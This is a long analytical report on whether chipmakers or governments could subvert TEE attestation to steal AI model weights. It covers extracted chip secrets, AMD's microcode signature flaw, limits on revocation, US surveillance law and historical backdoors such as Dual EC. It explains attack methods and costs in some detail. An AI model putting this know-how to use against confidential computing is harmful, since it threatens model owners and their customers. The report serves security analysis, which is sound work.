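A vendor that declares a vulnerable version healthy gives attackers more time to use a flaw they already know about. Intel could do this by signing a favourable rating, and AMD by not raising the version number. An AI company can set a stricter minimum version, but only if it knows about the flaw. Because customers normally see the same rating, the vendor would have to expose all of them to target one. Intel might be able to target a single customer through its Trust Authority, which can identify who is making a request and could return a different answer.

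A chipmaker can refuse to certify a chip without anyone's cooperation. According to Intel's documentation, an unregistered server can still run SGX but cannot perform remote attestation. When a microcode update raises the security version, which generally happens no more than twice a year, servers with several processors generate new keys. Intel must evaluate these keys before it can certify the server at the new level, so it could cut off an operator by declining to do so after the next update. AMD can target a specific cloud provider because it identifies providers that request VLEKs by the name in their connection certificates. A refusal reveals no secrets, but it could push a customer onto another server that the attacker controls.

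### What a victim could notice

Verification software is designed on the assumption that the chipmaker is honest, so it cannot detect a forgery made with the right keys. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody can make a TEE sign false measurements and that the system for certifying hardware is secure. A victim would need evidence from outside the attestation report to detect the forgery.

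If the AI company keeps a list of the operator's chips, it may detect a forgery by noticing an unfamiliar chip identifier, or the same chip apparently running in two places. A dishonest operator could avoid the duplicate by taking the real chip offline first. VLEK certificates omit the identifier, which makes this check even harder.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking a virtual machine to a TPM, a separate security chip, in a known data centre. An impostor elsewhere would lack the TPM's evidence, so the scheme might stop a thief who had only the processor vendor's keys. However, the scheme assumes the cloud provider's infrastructure is trustworthy, and its threat model excludes fraudulent manufacturer certificates and malicious microcode.

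Malicious firmware leaves better evidence than a forged report. An investigator who recovered the file could show that it carried the vendor's signature and did something it should not. But the file is on the operator's server, where the AI company normally cannot look. Public logs of firmware help only if reports identify the exact file. Shen and Qin discuss deriving the attestation key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Altered firmware would then produce a different key, which AMD would have to certify separately. The disadvantage is that AMD could no longer sign as an older version or ship several releases under one version number.

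### Does the attacker need both the vendor and the host?

The best defence of the present arrangement is that a successful theft usually takes two parties, because the vendor has the keys and the operator has the server with the encrypted weights. Each would have to trust the other to keep quiet, and exposure could ruin a vendor whose customers rely on its signature. This is a good answer to worries about a dishonest administrator or an operator that wants to steal a model, since neither is likely to persuade AMD to help.

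A chipmaker's fear of exposure is a weaker safeguard against theft or a rogue employee than against misuse by the company itself. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) contrasts security based on economics with security based on physics and cryptography, and quotes earlier work warning that one malicious employee can compromise a component used in many products. An employee who sells a chip's secret doesn't bear the company's losses. Fear of exposure also deters less when detection is unlikely, and a forged report used once against one customer might never be discovered.

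The defence also assumes that the host has little reason to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host because cheap physical attacks can extract signing keys. When an AI company installs its model on a customer's own servers, the host is a customer who may want the weights and has physical access to the machine. The secrecy of the weights then depends on the customer not obtaining the chipmaker's keys.

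AWS is both the vendor and the host for its Nitro enclaves, so it would not need an outside accomplice, and no second company could refuse or expose the plan. It would have a great deal to lose, perhaps more than a chipmaker, because its cloud customers could leave. Vendors and hosts that are separate companies also work closely together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the confidential computing services of Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators, though this isn't evidence of collusion.

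The argument is weakest when one state has authority over both companies. AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and the three largest American cloud providers are all based in the United States. If a government could order a chipmaker to sign malicious firmware and a cloud provider to install it, neither company would need a motive, and the companies would bear most of the commercial damage if the operation became public. If the host were in another country, the government would have to break in or recruit someone there. A foreign host helps most against malicious firmware, which somebody has to install on the right server. To steal a model with a forged report, the government would need only a copy of the encrypted weights and access to a key service that accepts the report.

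## Have chipmakers' keys and signing checks failed before?

Researchers have repeatedly extracted attestation secrets from AMD and Intel chips, and a Google team found that AMD processors would accept microcode AMD had not signed. None of them needed to steal a signing key from the chipmaker. The damage depends largely on how many chips share the secret or check that failed. Some of the extracted secrets belong to a single chip, others to a whole product line, and one faulty check was in every generation of AMD's EPYC server processors.

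| Case | Hardware | Access needed | What the researchers reported getting | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, 2019 | First-generation EPYC (Naples) | Rewriting the motherboard's flash memory, sometimes remotely | Attestation keys of three chips | One chip per theft |
| AMD, 2021 | First three EPYC generations | Physical | Attestation secrets and control of the security coprocessor | One chip per theft |
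| Intel, 2024 | Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost PC processors | Physical | An SGX root key, still encrypted | One chip |
| Intel, 2025 | Apollo Lake, a similar line | Physical | The key that encrypts the management engine's fuses | Product line |
| Intel, 2026 | Gemini Lake | Physical | The key that encrypts a chip's SGX key | Product line |
| AMD, 2026 | Third-generation EPYC (Milan) | Administrator rights and rewriting the flash memory | The secret behind a chip's attestation keys | One chip per theft, through flaws in the whole line |
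| AMD, 2025 | EPYC generations one to five | Administrator rights | The ability to load altered microcode | Every EPYC generation |

### Keys from individual chips

The first version of AMD's SEV gave each processor a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which served the same purpose as the VCEK but stayed the same for the life of the chip. Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted the CEKs of three Naples processors (*Insecure Until Proven Updated*, 2019). As proof, they published a signature over the paper's title that anyone could check against AMD's certificates.

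Researchers exploited a flaw in how the security coprocessor checked its firmware. AMD confirmed the flaw and had already patched it, but the processors still accepted any older firmware with AMD's signature, so an operator could reinstall the flawed version and extract the key. Customers could not detect this, because the CEK was the same whichever firmware was running.

For SEV-SNP, AMD replaced the CEK with the version-dependent VCEK. In 2021, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues were still able to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives all its VCEKs. They briefly disturbed the coprocessor's power supply to make it run their own code. The equipment cost about $40, and preparing a server took less than four hours. After that, a successful attack took between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the processor. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

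AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. That is reasonable for attacks that require opening a particular server in a guarded data centre, but less reassuring when the attacker wants a key, because they can extract one from a processor they bought and use it elsewhere.

The Intel case involves a much less important chip. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor and that the root seal key was also compromised. Intel (2024) replied that he had physical access to a machine without current patches or the recommended write protection. It added that the key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would endanger only that system.

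According to heise online, the processor was a cheap Celeron that Intel had discontinued years earlier, and the attack was not relevant to current confidential computing servers. The US government put Positive Technologies on an embargo list in 2021, and a press report says the company is accused of supporting Russian intelligence. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, but Intel mainly disputed how useful the extracted key was.

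### Failures across a product line

Intel's 2024 reply relied on the root key being encrypted. In March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had also extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) describes this as the key that decrypts a device's own SGX key. If he is right, the encryption no longer protects these chips, though an attacker would still have to read the encrypted secret from each one.

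Intel said the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and that TDX was safe. In an advisory revised in April 2026, Intel (2022) credits Ermolov with the research and describes the flaw as the use of a "default cryptographic key in the hardware". It rates the severity as medium and plans no further fixes, only guidance for manufacturers and an update to its certification service.

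The March 2025 claim concerned a different key. Intel's Converged Security and Management Engine is a security coprocessor with secrets in fuses, separate from those for SGX. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* explains that these secrets are unique to each chip, but all chips of the same microarchitecture share the key that encrypts them. It says only new hardware can fix the flaw that exposed the shared key. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) counters that systems with current firmware and the recommended factory settings are not susceptible.

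Both statements can be true, because Intel's measures make it harder to extract secrets from a properly configured machine but cannot make a shared key secret again once somebody has it. Anyone with that key would still need the encrypted fuse contents of a particular chip. Positive Technologies says an attacker could read them with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

Intel's 2025 list of potentially affected products included the C620 series of server chipsets. But the root secrets for SGX and TDX are in the processor, so a compromised chipset key does not by itself expose a server's attestation key. None of the three claims shows that anyone has extracted a root key from a Xeon, Intel's server processor. They do show the risk in the arrangement that CENSUS described for TDX servers, where processors of the same design also share a key that encrypts their fuses. Current servers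 have failed in another way. In the TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, researchers used devices on the memory bus to defeat TEE protections. Shen and Qin report that TEE.fail recovered an Intel TDX server's provisioning certification key, and *Attestable Audit* puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000.

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of an AMD Milan processor without opening the server, using only software and the control an operator normally has over its own machines. They combined two flaws. The first is in the chip's startup code, which nobody can update, and involves a firmware encryption key that every Milan processor shares. It let them run their own code under an old firmware version. AMD's 2021 update had raised the version number, so code running under the old firmware should have been able to obtain only outdated attestation keys. The second flaw removed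 this protection. AMD had blocked software from reading the secret in the chip's fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them, which let Shen and Qin work out the secret.

With the secret, the researchers could forge reports even for firmware AMD had not yet released. They have published the full attack code. Asad and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the VCEK is only as secure as the hardware and firmware around it.

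AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the startup flaw a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because exploiting it depended on the older attack. But the 2021 mitigation does not rule out that attack, because the operator chooses which firmware to install and Milan lets it go back to the vulnerable version. Once the operator has the secret, it can forge reports showing that the newest firmware is running.

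The startup flaw does not affect AMD's two later generations, because they also check the firmware after decrypting it. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another problem that Shen reported, which could let someone with physical access run code on the coprocessor in Milan and both later generations. AMD considers this outside its threat model but released fixes in November and December 2025. AMD does not say whether the problem exposes attestation secrets.

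### The faulty check in every EPYC generation

Microcode is the low-level instructions inside a processor, and AMD changes it through signed updates. Google's researchers found a flaw in the signature check that let anyone with administrator rights on a server, including its operator, load their own microcode. AMD lists all five EPYC generations as affected and warns that the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, could compromise the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine.

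The cause was a basic error in the cryptography. According to Google, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (2025), the check used CMAC, a function designed to work with a secret key. Someone who knows the key can construct different messages that produce the same result. From its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation, AMD used an example key printed in a public standard from NIST, the US standards agency. A contributor to the list suggests that AMD did not realise the key had to be secret.

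On an unpatched server, this flaw gave an attacker much the same power as AMD's microcode signing key. AMD released updates for the first four EPYC generations in December 2024 and added the fifth to its list of affected products in April 2025. Customers using SEV-SNP can confirm from the attestation report that the server has the fix. The first two generations lack SEV-SNP, so customers on those servers have no equivalent check.

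Operators can also install only part of the fix. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, its SEV firmware update does not fix the microcode flaw, but lets the attestation report reflect the microcode fix. A relying party therefore has to check the reported microcode version as well.

### Why one stolen key can matter to everyone

A relying party usually accepts a report from any genuine chip with acceptable firmware. If it accepts any genuine Milan processor, an attacker who steals a secret from one Milan processor can impersonate a secure server. The attacker can choose the weakest model on the accepted list, buy one, and steal its secret.

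A key extracted from one processor can endanger a virtual machine on another server that has no flaw of its own. Buhren and colleagues pointed out that with the original SEV, an attacker with any extracted CEK could pose as the destination of a migration and decrypt the machine's memory. The 2021 work found that the stolen key had to come from the same processor generation as the victim's, and that some systems also required a signature from the cloud provider, which an insider might be able to obtain.

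Researchers have carried out this kind of impersonation against PowerDVD, a commercial program that plays Blu-ray films and used SGX to protect the decryption keys. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how they extracted attestation keys from an outdated Intel PC and used them to sign their own reports. The vendor's server could not distinguish their program from a real enclave and sent it the decryption keys.

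The same researchers attacked Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions. Every participating enclave held the same master secret, so one vulnerable machine could expose it. They obtained the secret, which could decrypt all private transactions since the chain began. An AI company whose key service gives the same model key to many servers has a similar weakness, because an impostor needs to fool the service only once to get the key.

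### The limits of revocation

If a relying party knows which chip's key has been extracted, it can refuse that chip, and the vendor can revoke the chip's certificate. Buhren and colleagues reported their extracted keys to AMD in 2019 for this purpose, but a thief would not report a stolen key. The original SEV, however, had no mechanism for revoking a CEK, which stayed valid for as long as the processor existed, according to Buhren, Jacob and colleagues.

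Requiring newer firmware helps against the microcode flaw, but not against someone who has a Milan chip's root secret. A relying party that does not know which chips' secrets have been exposed can be sure of avoiding those chips only by refusing all Milan processors. AMD gives Milan a separate root certificate, so a verifier can reject the whole family and still accept newer ones. An AI company renting the latest servers would lose little, but an operator with many Milan machines could lose their value for confidential computing.

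A vendor can also try to stop chips from accepting old firmware. AMD told the 2019 researchers that it could use a fuse setting to make Naples processors reject everything signed with the existing key. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even if it had, CEKs stolen earlier would still have worked.

Revocation also takes time, because honest operators need a chance to install the fix. Intel learned of the ÆPIC Leak from its discoverers in December 2021, and they published it in August 2022. Intel originally planned to have its attestation service enforce the fix in March 2023, then moved the date forward to November 2022. Some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023 for the fix. In the meantime, SGX.Fail registered a vulnerable machine with Secret Network, even though the attack code was already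 public.

A relying party may also ignore the vendor's warning. PowerDVD accepted outdated machines because its customers would not reliably install motherboard updates. Intel's planned change for Gemini Lake has the same limit, since each relying party decides what to do with the new information.

Revocation cannot recover anything an impostor has already received. Secret Network stopped new registrations in October 2022 and began work on replacing its master secret, but it could no longer guarantee the privacy of past transactions. An AI company could likewise stop trusting a stolen chip, but it could not retrieve model weights that had already been copied.

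### The chipmakers' own signing keys

No root signing key belonging to AMD, Intel or NVIDIA is publicly known to have leaked. The attackers described above took secrets from chips or bypassed the chips' checks. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign the key below it. However, the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no key has been stolen, because a thief would have every reason to keep quiet.

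If AI makes the skilled labour needed for an intrusion cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford an attempt on a chipmaker, though this is an inference rather than a documented trend. Other systems may be easier targets than the root key. AMD's certificate service has to answer requests over the internet and appears to need chip secrets to do so, and every vendor needs a working system for signing new firmware. An intruder who could misuse either system might not have to copy a root key.

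## Could a government compel or secretly subvert a chipmaker?

A government can order a chipmaker to help or can recruit an insider, so it may not need to break in. The United States matters most because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. US law lets intelligence agencies demand secret help from companies that provide services, but whether that power covers a company in its role as a chipmaker is unsettled. No public case shows a government forcing a chipmaker to forge an attestation or sign malicious firmware. But intelligence agencies have secretly controlled or weakened other encryption products, in one case for almost fifty years.

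### What Section 702 allows

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies make American companies help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. According to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), a statement to the Senate by a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify each year the broad categories of information they want. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews the certification and the procedures but does not approve individual targets. The official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary.

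The government then sends directives to companies. One directive, reproduced in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022), required the company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, in a way that kept the collection secret. A company can challenge a directive before the court. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

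A cloud provider can hand over only what it has, which for a confidential virtual machine is mostly ciphertext. Unlike with an ordinary server, an agency that wants the contents therefore has a reason to approach the chipmaker.

Section 702 does not allow the government to target Americans, and the law counts companies incorporated in the United States as Americans, so an American AI company's model is not a lawful target. A French or Indian company's model could be, if the government expected to get foreign intelligence from it. That test is loose because the legal definition of foreign intelligence includes information related to the conduct of US foreign affairs.

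### The 2024 amendment and the rulings behind it

The government can send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the definition covered telecommunications carriers, email and similar services, cloud computing services, and a catch-all category for other communication services.

In 2022 a company whose name is still secret asked the court to limit a directive it had received. The published ruling also omits what the company does, but Goitein cites a press report that it was a data centre for cloud computing. Judge Rudolph Contreras sided with the company. He considered each service separately instead of classifying the whole company, and he read the catch-all category as covering only services similar to the others on the list. He also cited earlier rulings that a mobile phone does not provide a communication service merely because people communicate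 with it. He wrote that the government should go to Congress if it wanted wider powers. A higher court affirmed his order in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023).

Congress widened the definition in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* gives the amended text. The older categories remained, and RISAA added a new one next to the catch-all:

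| | Catch-all before RISAA | Category that RISAA added |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "any other communication service provider" | "any other service provider" |
| With access to what | "wire or electronic communications", in transit or in storage | "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" such communications |
| Exceptions | None | Businesses that are mainly hotels and similar lodging, homes, community facilities or food services |

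RISAA also added "custodian" to the officers, employees and agents of these companies whom the government can direct to help.

### Are Intel and AMD covered as hardware makers?

The 2024 law's definition of a service provider mentions neither manufacturers nor chips. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the new category as service providers with access to equipment and does not extend it to the equipment's makers. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that hardware manufacturers now "explicitly" fall within the law and that secret orders can force Intel and AMD to cooperate, but it cites no statutory text, and the claim is wrong as stated.

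There is a better argument for the weaker claim that Intel and AMD are covered as ordinary businesses. According to the Brennan Center's *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion*, "Almost every business in the United States fits this definition", because most businesses provide some service and all of them use phones or computers. But on that reading, the government would get access only to communications on the companies' own equipment, not to every server with their chips in it.

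Whether the definition goes further depends on the words "service" and "access". Selling a processor is not normally a service, but chipmakers also run services, including AMD's Key Distribution System, Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's attestation service. If a court examined each service separately, as Contreras did, it could find that a chipmaker was a provider when answering certificate requests but not when selling chips. A directive might then demand records of which servers a foreign target had checked.

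It is less clear whether a chipmaker has "access" to a customer's server. It cannot log in, but it can sign firmware that the server will accept. Contreras noted that "access" can mean the ability to enter a system, but did not decide how far the word extends. A government lawyer could argue that the power to sign firmware counts as such an ability. The chipmaker could answer that it can't install anything without the operator. Critics' examples support the chipmaker. ZwillGen's *House Intelligence Committee FISA "Reform" Bill* (2023), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, lists data centres, landlords and cleaning services among the newly covered companies, all of which can physically reach the equipment.

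The government promised to use the amendment narrowly. Attorney General Merrick Garland told senators that it was a technical change in response to the court's ruling. In a letter quoted in The Hill's *DOJ courts Senate on warrantless spy bill ahead of looming deadline*, the Justice Department said that the number of technology companies concerned was "extremely small" and that the drafting was meant to avoid alerting foreign adversaries. It also promised Congress a classified list of the companies and a report every six months. Goitein points out that the promise does not bind later administrations. That year's defence act left out a draft, published by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, that would have limited the new category by law to the type of service in the 2022 case.

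The law may therefore apply to Intel and AMD, most plausibly through their online services. There is no public evidence that the government has ever used it that way.

### A law that has lapsed but still operates

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. Collection continues, since the repeal leaves existing orders and directives in force until they expire, and companies must still comply with them. The court approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, according to lawmakers and aides cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Some lawmakers fear that companies will go to court rather than comply, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected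 such challenges to fail.

Supporters of the law want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has argued that Congress should act now because the next one would pass a very different version. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

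The main dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a requirement would not protect a foreign AI company. A less prominent Senate bill, S. 3893, matters more to chipmakers because it would also narrow the definition of a provider.

Even if Congress never renews Section 702, the government can still seek individual orders under Title I of FISA. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a much higher bar than Section 702 sets. But a Title I order can require help from a carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person", so the government would not have to prove that a chipmaker is a communication service provider. The argument over RISAA's definition might therefore hardly matter if the government wants to surveil one important foreign target.

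### Handing over a key is easier than writing new firmware

A government could demand several kinds of help from a chipmaker, and the law is clearer for some than for others. The most familiar demand is for information the company already has, which could include certificate records and chip secrets.

The nearest precedent concerns Lavabit, a small American email company. In 2013 a federal court ordered its owner to hand over the private keys that protected all his customers' connections, because the FBI was investigating one customer. He resisted, was fined for contempt, then gave up the keys and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government may demand such keys.

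If AMD or Intel received a valid order for one of the chip secrets it appears to retain, it could comply by copying a number, without any engineer having to write new code. Erasing a secret protects customers against court orders as well as theft, because the company no longer has it to hand over. Intel says it erases the root seal key.

The government could also ask for technical assistance, such as help understanding or operating an undocumented debugging feature. A federal appeals court considered a comparable request in 2003. The FBI wanted a company that ran an emergency communication system in cars to let agents listen to conversations inside one of them. The court accepted that the company could have a duty to help, but rejected the order because the law required a minimum of interference with the emergency service and listening would have disabled it. Malicious firmware that left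 a server working normally would pass that test, so the ruling offers a chipmaker little protection.

An order to write and sign new code requires more of the company, which must create something false and vouch for it. A gag order can accompany any of these demands, and it can do harm by itself. If a court forbade a chipmaker to disclose that an agency had taken a secret or was using a flaw, customers would go on trusting the affected chips.

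### The FBI's attempt to make Apple sign code

In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The software was to disable the erasure, remove the delays between guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. Apple was to tie it to the phone's unique identifier so that it would not run on any other phone. Such software is technically close to firmware that acts only on one processor.

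The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows courts to issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it was, and whether the government needed its help.

Apple argued that Congress had never authorised such an order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and said that forcing it to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department replied in a footnote that it had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it assumed Apple would like that even less, but that it could do so if Apple preferred.

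In late March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case before any higher court decided who was right. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused to order Apple to unlock a phone in a drug investigation, but his ruling doesn't bind other courts. It is therefore still unclear whether American law allows the government to compel a company to sign software.

A chipmaker might be in a weaker position than Apple was. The government pursued Apple in open court, which allowed the company to seek support from the public and other technology firms. If the government wanted a chipmaker's help with foreign intelligence, it would probably demand it in secret. The phone's owner, the county that had employed the attacker, had also agreed to the search, whereas an AI company would not know that its key service was being deceived. A chipmaker could still argue that signing malicious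 firmware would damage trust in its products worldwide. Apple made a similar argument, and no court has said how much weight it deserves.

### Britain and China

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to build or keep the ability to assist with surveillance. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator needs permission to reveal that it exists. The authorities need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

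In early 2025, according to the Washington Post, Britain ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused. A company can sometimes respond to such an order by withdrawing a feature, which also warns customers. Chipmakers would find that harder, because withdrawing attestation from processors they have already sold would make those processors useless for confidential computing.

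The British definition of a telecommunications operator is broad, but like the American one, it centres on communication services and systems. It is just as doubtful whether the British definition covers a company that only supplies processors.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore hardly argue, as an American one might under US law, that its type of business is not covered. The law also does not require an agency to get court approval before asking for help.

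Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, obtained a legal opinion in 2018 that Chinese law does not empower the authorities to order manufacturers to install backdoors. The opinion is based on the phrase "in accordance with law" in Article 7 and on the absence of any specific power to demand a backdoor. This may be a sound reading of the text, but it assumes that a company could enforce that reading against the security services. American companies have challenged surveillance orders in court, and the company in the 2022 case won. American companies are better protected in this respect, although Congress changed the law less than two years after the first ruling.

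### What the US government's stake in Intel changes

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money already promised to the company, mostly subsidies for chip factories. Some of it came from a programme called Secure Enclave, which funds chip manufacturing for the military and is unrelated to Intel's SGX enclaves.

The government's stake in Intel gives it no new power to demand keys or signatures. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The laws described above apply whether or not the government owns shares in a company, so AMD and NVIDIA are as exposed to them as Intel.

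The US government's stake may still affect how Intel reacts to an informal request. A company that depends on the government for subsidies and contracts, and has it as a major shareholder, has more to lose by refusing. But ownership also gives the government a reason not to ask, because a scandal over a backdoor would reduce the value of its shares. Outsiders can't measure either effect. For a foreign customer, Intel has become harder to describe as independent of Washington.

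### Three documented cases of covert influence

The best-known example of a government owning a security vendor is much more extreme. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They then had the company sell many customers machines whose encryption the agencies could break.

| Case | Who knew | How long it lasted | How it surfaced |
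|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The CIA, the BND and a few of the company's managers, and Swiss intelligence from 1993 | Secret ownership from 1970 to 2018, without the BND after about 1993 | Press reports in the 1990s, then internal agency histories that the Washington Post and two broadcasters obtained in 2020 |
| Dual EC random number generator | Presumably people at the National Security Agency (NSA), while outsiders suspected a backdoor by 2007 | In a US standard from 2006 to 2014 | Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, in September 2013 |
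| The NSA's programme to influence commercial products | The NSA and some cooperating companies | At least 2011 to 2013 | The same leak |

Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned the company. Some engineers noticed weaknesses and tried to fix them, and the company dismissed one of these engineers in 1977. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he apparently knew nothing about the arrangement. Newspapers then described it fairly accurately, yet the company went on selling machines for more than twenty years. The Soviet Union and China never trusted the company or became customers.

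Dual EC was different, because the weakness was in a published formula. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, and Dual EC generated them from two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step it used a secret number s, its internal state, as follows:

output = x-coordinate of s·Q, with 16 bits removed

next s = x-coordinate of s·P

Someone who chose the points so that P = e·Q and kept the number e could take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for its missing bits, and recover the point s·Q. Multiplying that point by e gives s·P, which reveals the next state and so every later output. Nobody else can feasibly calculate e from P and Q.

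Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack on the Dual EC random number generator in 2007. They showed that a backdoor was possible but could not show that anyone knew the secret number e. The NSA had supplied the standard points without explaining how it chose them. After the Snowden leak, the New York Times reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. According to Reuters, the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

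The design later helped another attacker. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) examines firewalls made by the American company Juniper, which used Dual EC with a different Q. In 2012 an intruder changed Q in Juniper's source code, which made it possible to decrypt its customers' traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015. If a chipmaker built a way to produce false attestations for its own government, someone else could take it over in the same way.

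The third case, the NSA's SIGINT Enabling Project, involves chipmakers most directly. The project had a budget of about $250 million a year. According to the leaked budget request, it worked with American and foreign technology companies to influence the design of commercial products, sometimes covertly, and to insert vulnerabilities into encryption systems. The New York Times reported that by 2013 the project had found ways into some encryption chips used by businesses and governments, either with the chipmakers' help or by exploiting flaws. It also cited a source who said that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into computer hardware that a foreign target had ordered. The newspaper did not name the chips or the manufacturer.

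Another leaked document showed NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment bound for foreign buyers, installing surveillance tools and sending the equipment on. The manufacturer did not need to know. An agency could in principle intercept a server in the same way, extract the secret from its processor using a published physical attack, and deliver the machine unaltered. This is an inference from known methods, and no public evidence shows that anyone has done it.

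### The NIST curves and the limits of suspicion

Suspicion of the NSA can also be mistaken. AMD's and Intel's attestation reports are signed using elliptic curves from a US standard adopted in 2000. The curves were generated from "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation. Some cryptographers worried that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. If so, it could have forged either company's attestations without that company's help.

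In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result. Earlier searchers had looked for an English joke phrase, because an NSA employee remembered using one.

The finding makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible, because a generator started from the clock leaves far less room for a hidden search than seeds of unknown origin. The NSA supplied unexplained numbers for both Dual EC and the curves, but Shumow and Ferguson could describe exactly how a backdoor in Dual EC would work, whereas nobody had found a weakness in the curves. The retained chip secrets resemble Dual EC because the method of misusing them is known, though there is no evidence that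 anyone has done so.

### What is documented about Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

The clearest public example of a government programme influencing a chipmaker's security firmware was defensive. In 2017 Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that disables most of Intel's Management Engine coprocessor after startup. Its name referred to High Assurance Platform, an NSA programme for secure computers. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting at the request of computer manufacturers whose customer was evaluating that programme. The setting does not give anyone access, but Intel did ship an undocumented change to security firmware for a government-related customer, and outsiders discovered it only by reverse-engineering the firmware.

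No public court document or leak names Intel, AMD or NVIDIA as having handed over an attestation secret, signed malicious firmware for a government, or certified a false chip. In 2025, China accused NVIDIA of building backdoors into its H20 chips but published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied the accusation.

This silence is some evidence that such operations are not routine. Each would involve people at the company, and large surveillance programmes have tended to leak eventually. But copying a single chip secret might involve only one or two employees, far fewer than the six to ten people Apple thought it would need. Intel and AMD have also offered attestation for only about a decade, and a secret operation can stay hidden for longer. The CIA owned Crypto AG for more than twenty years before newspapers exposed it, and for almost fifty before documents proved it.

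## Can outsiders check the chipmakers' closed firmware?

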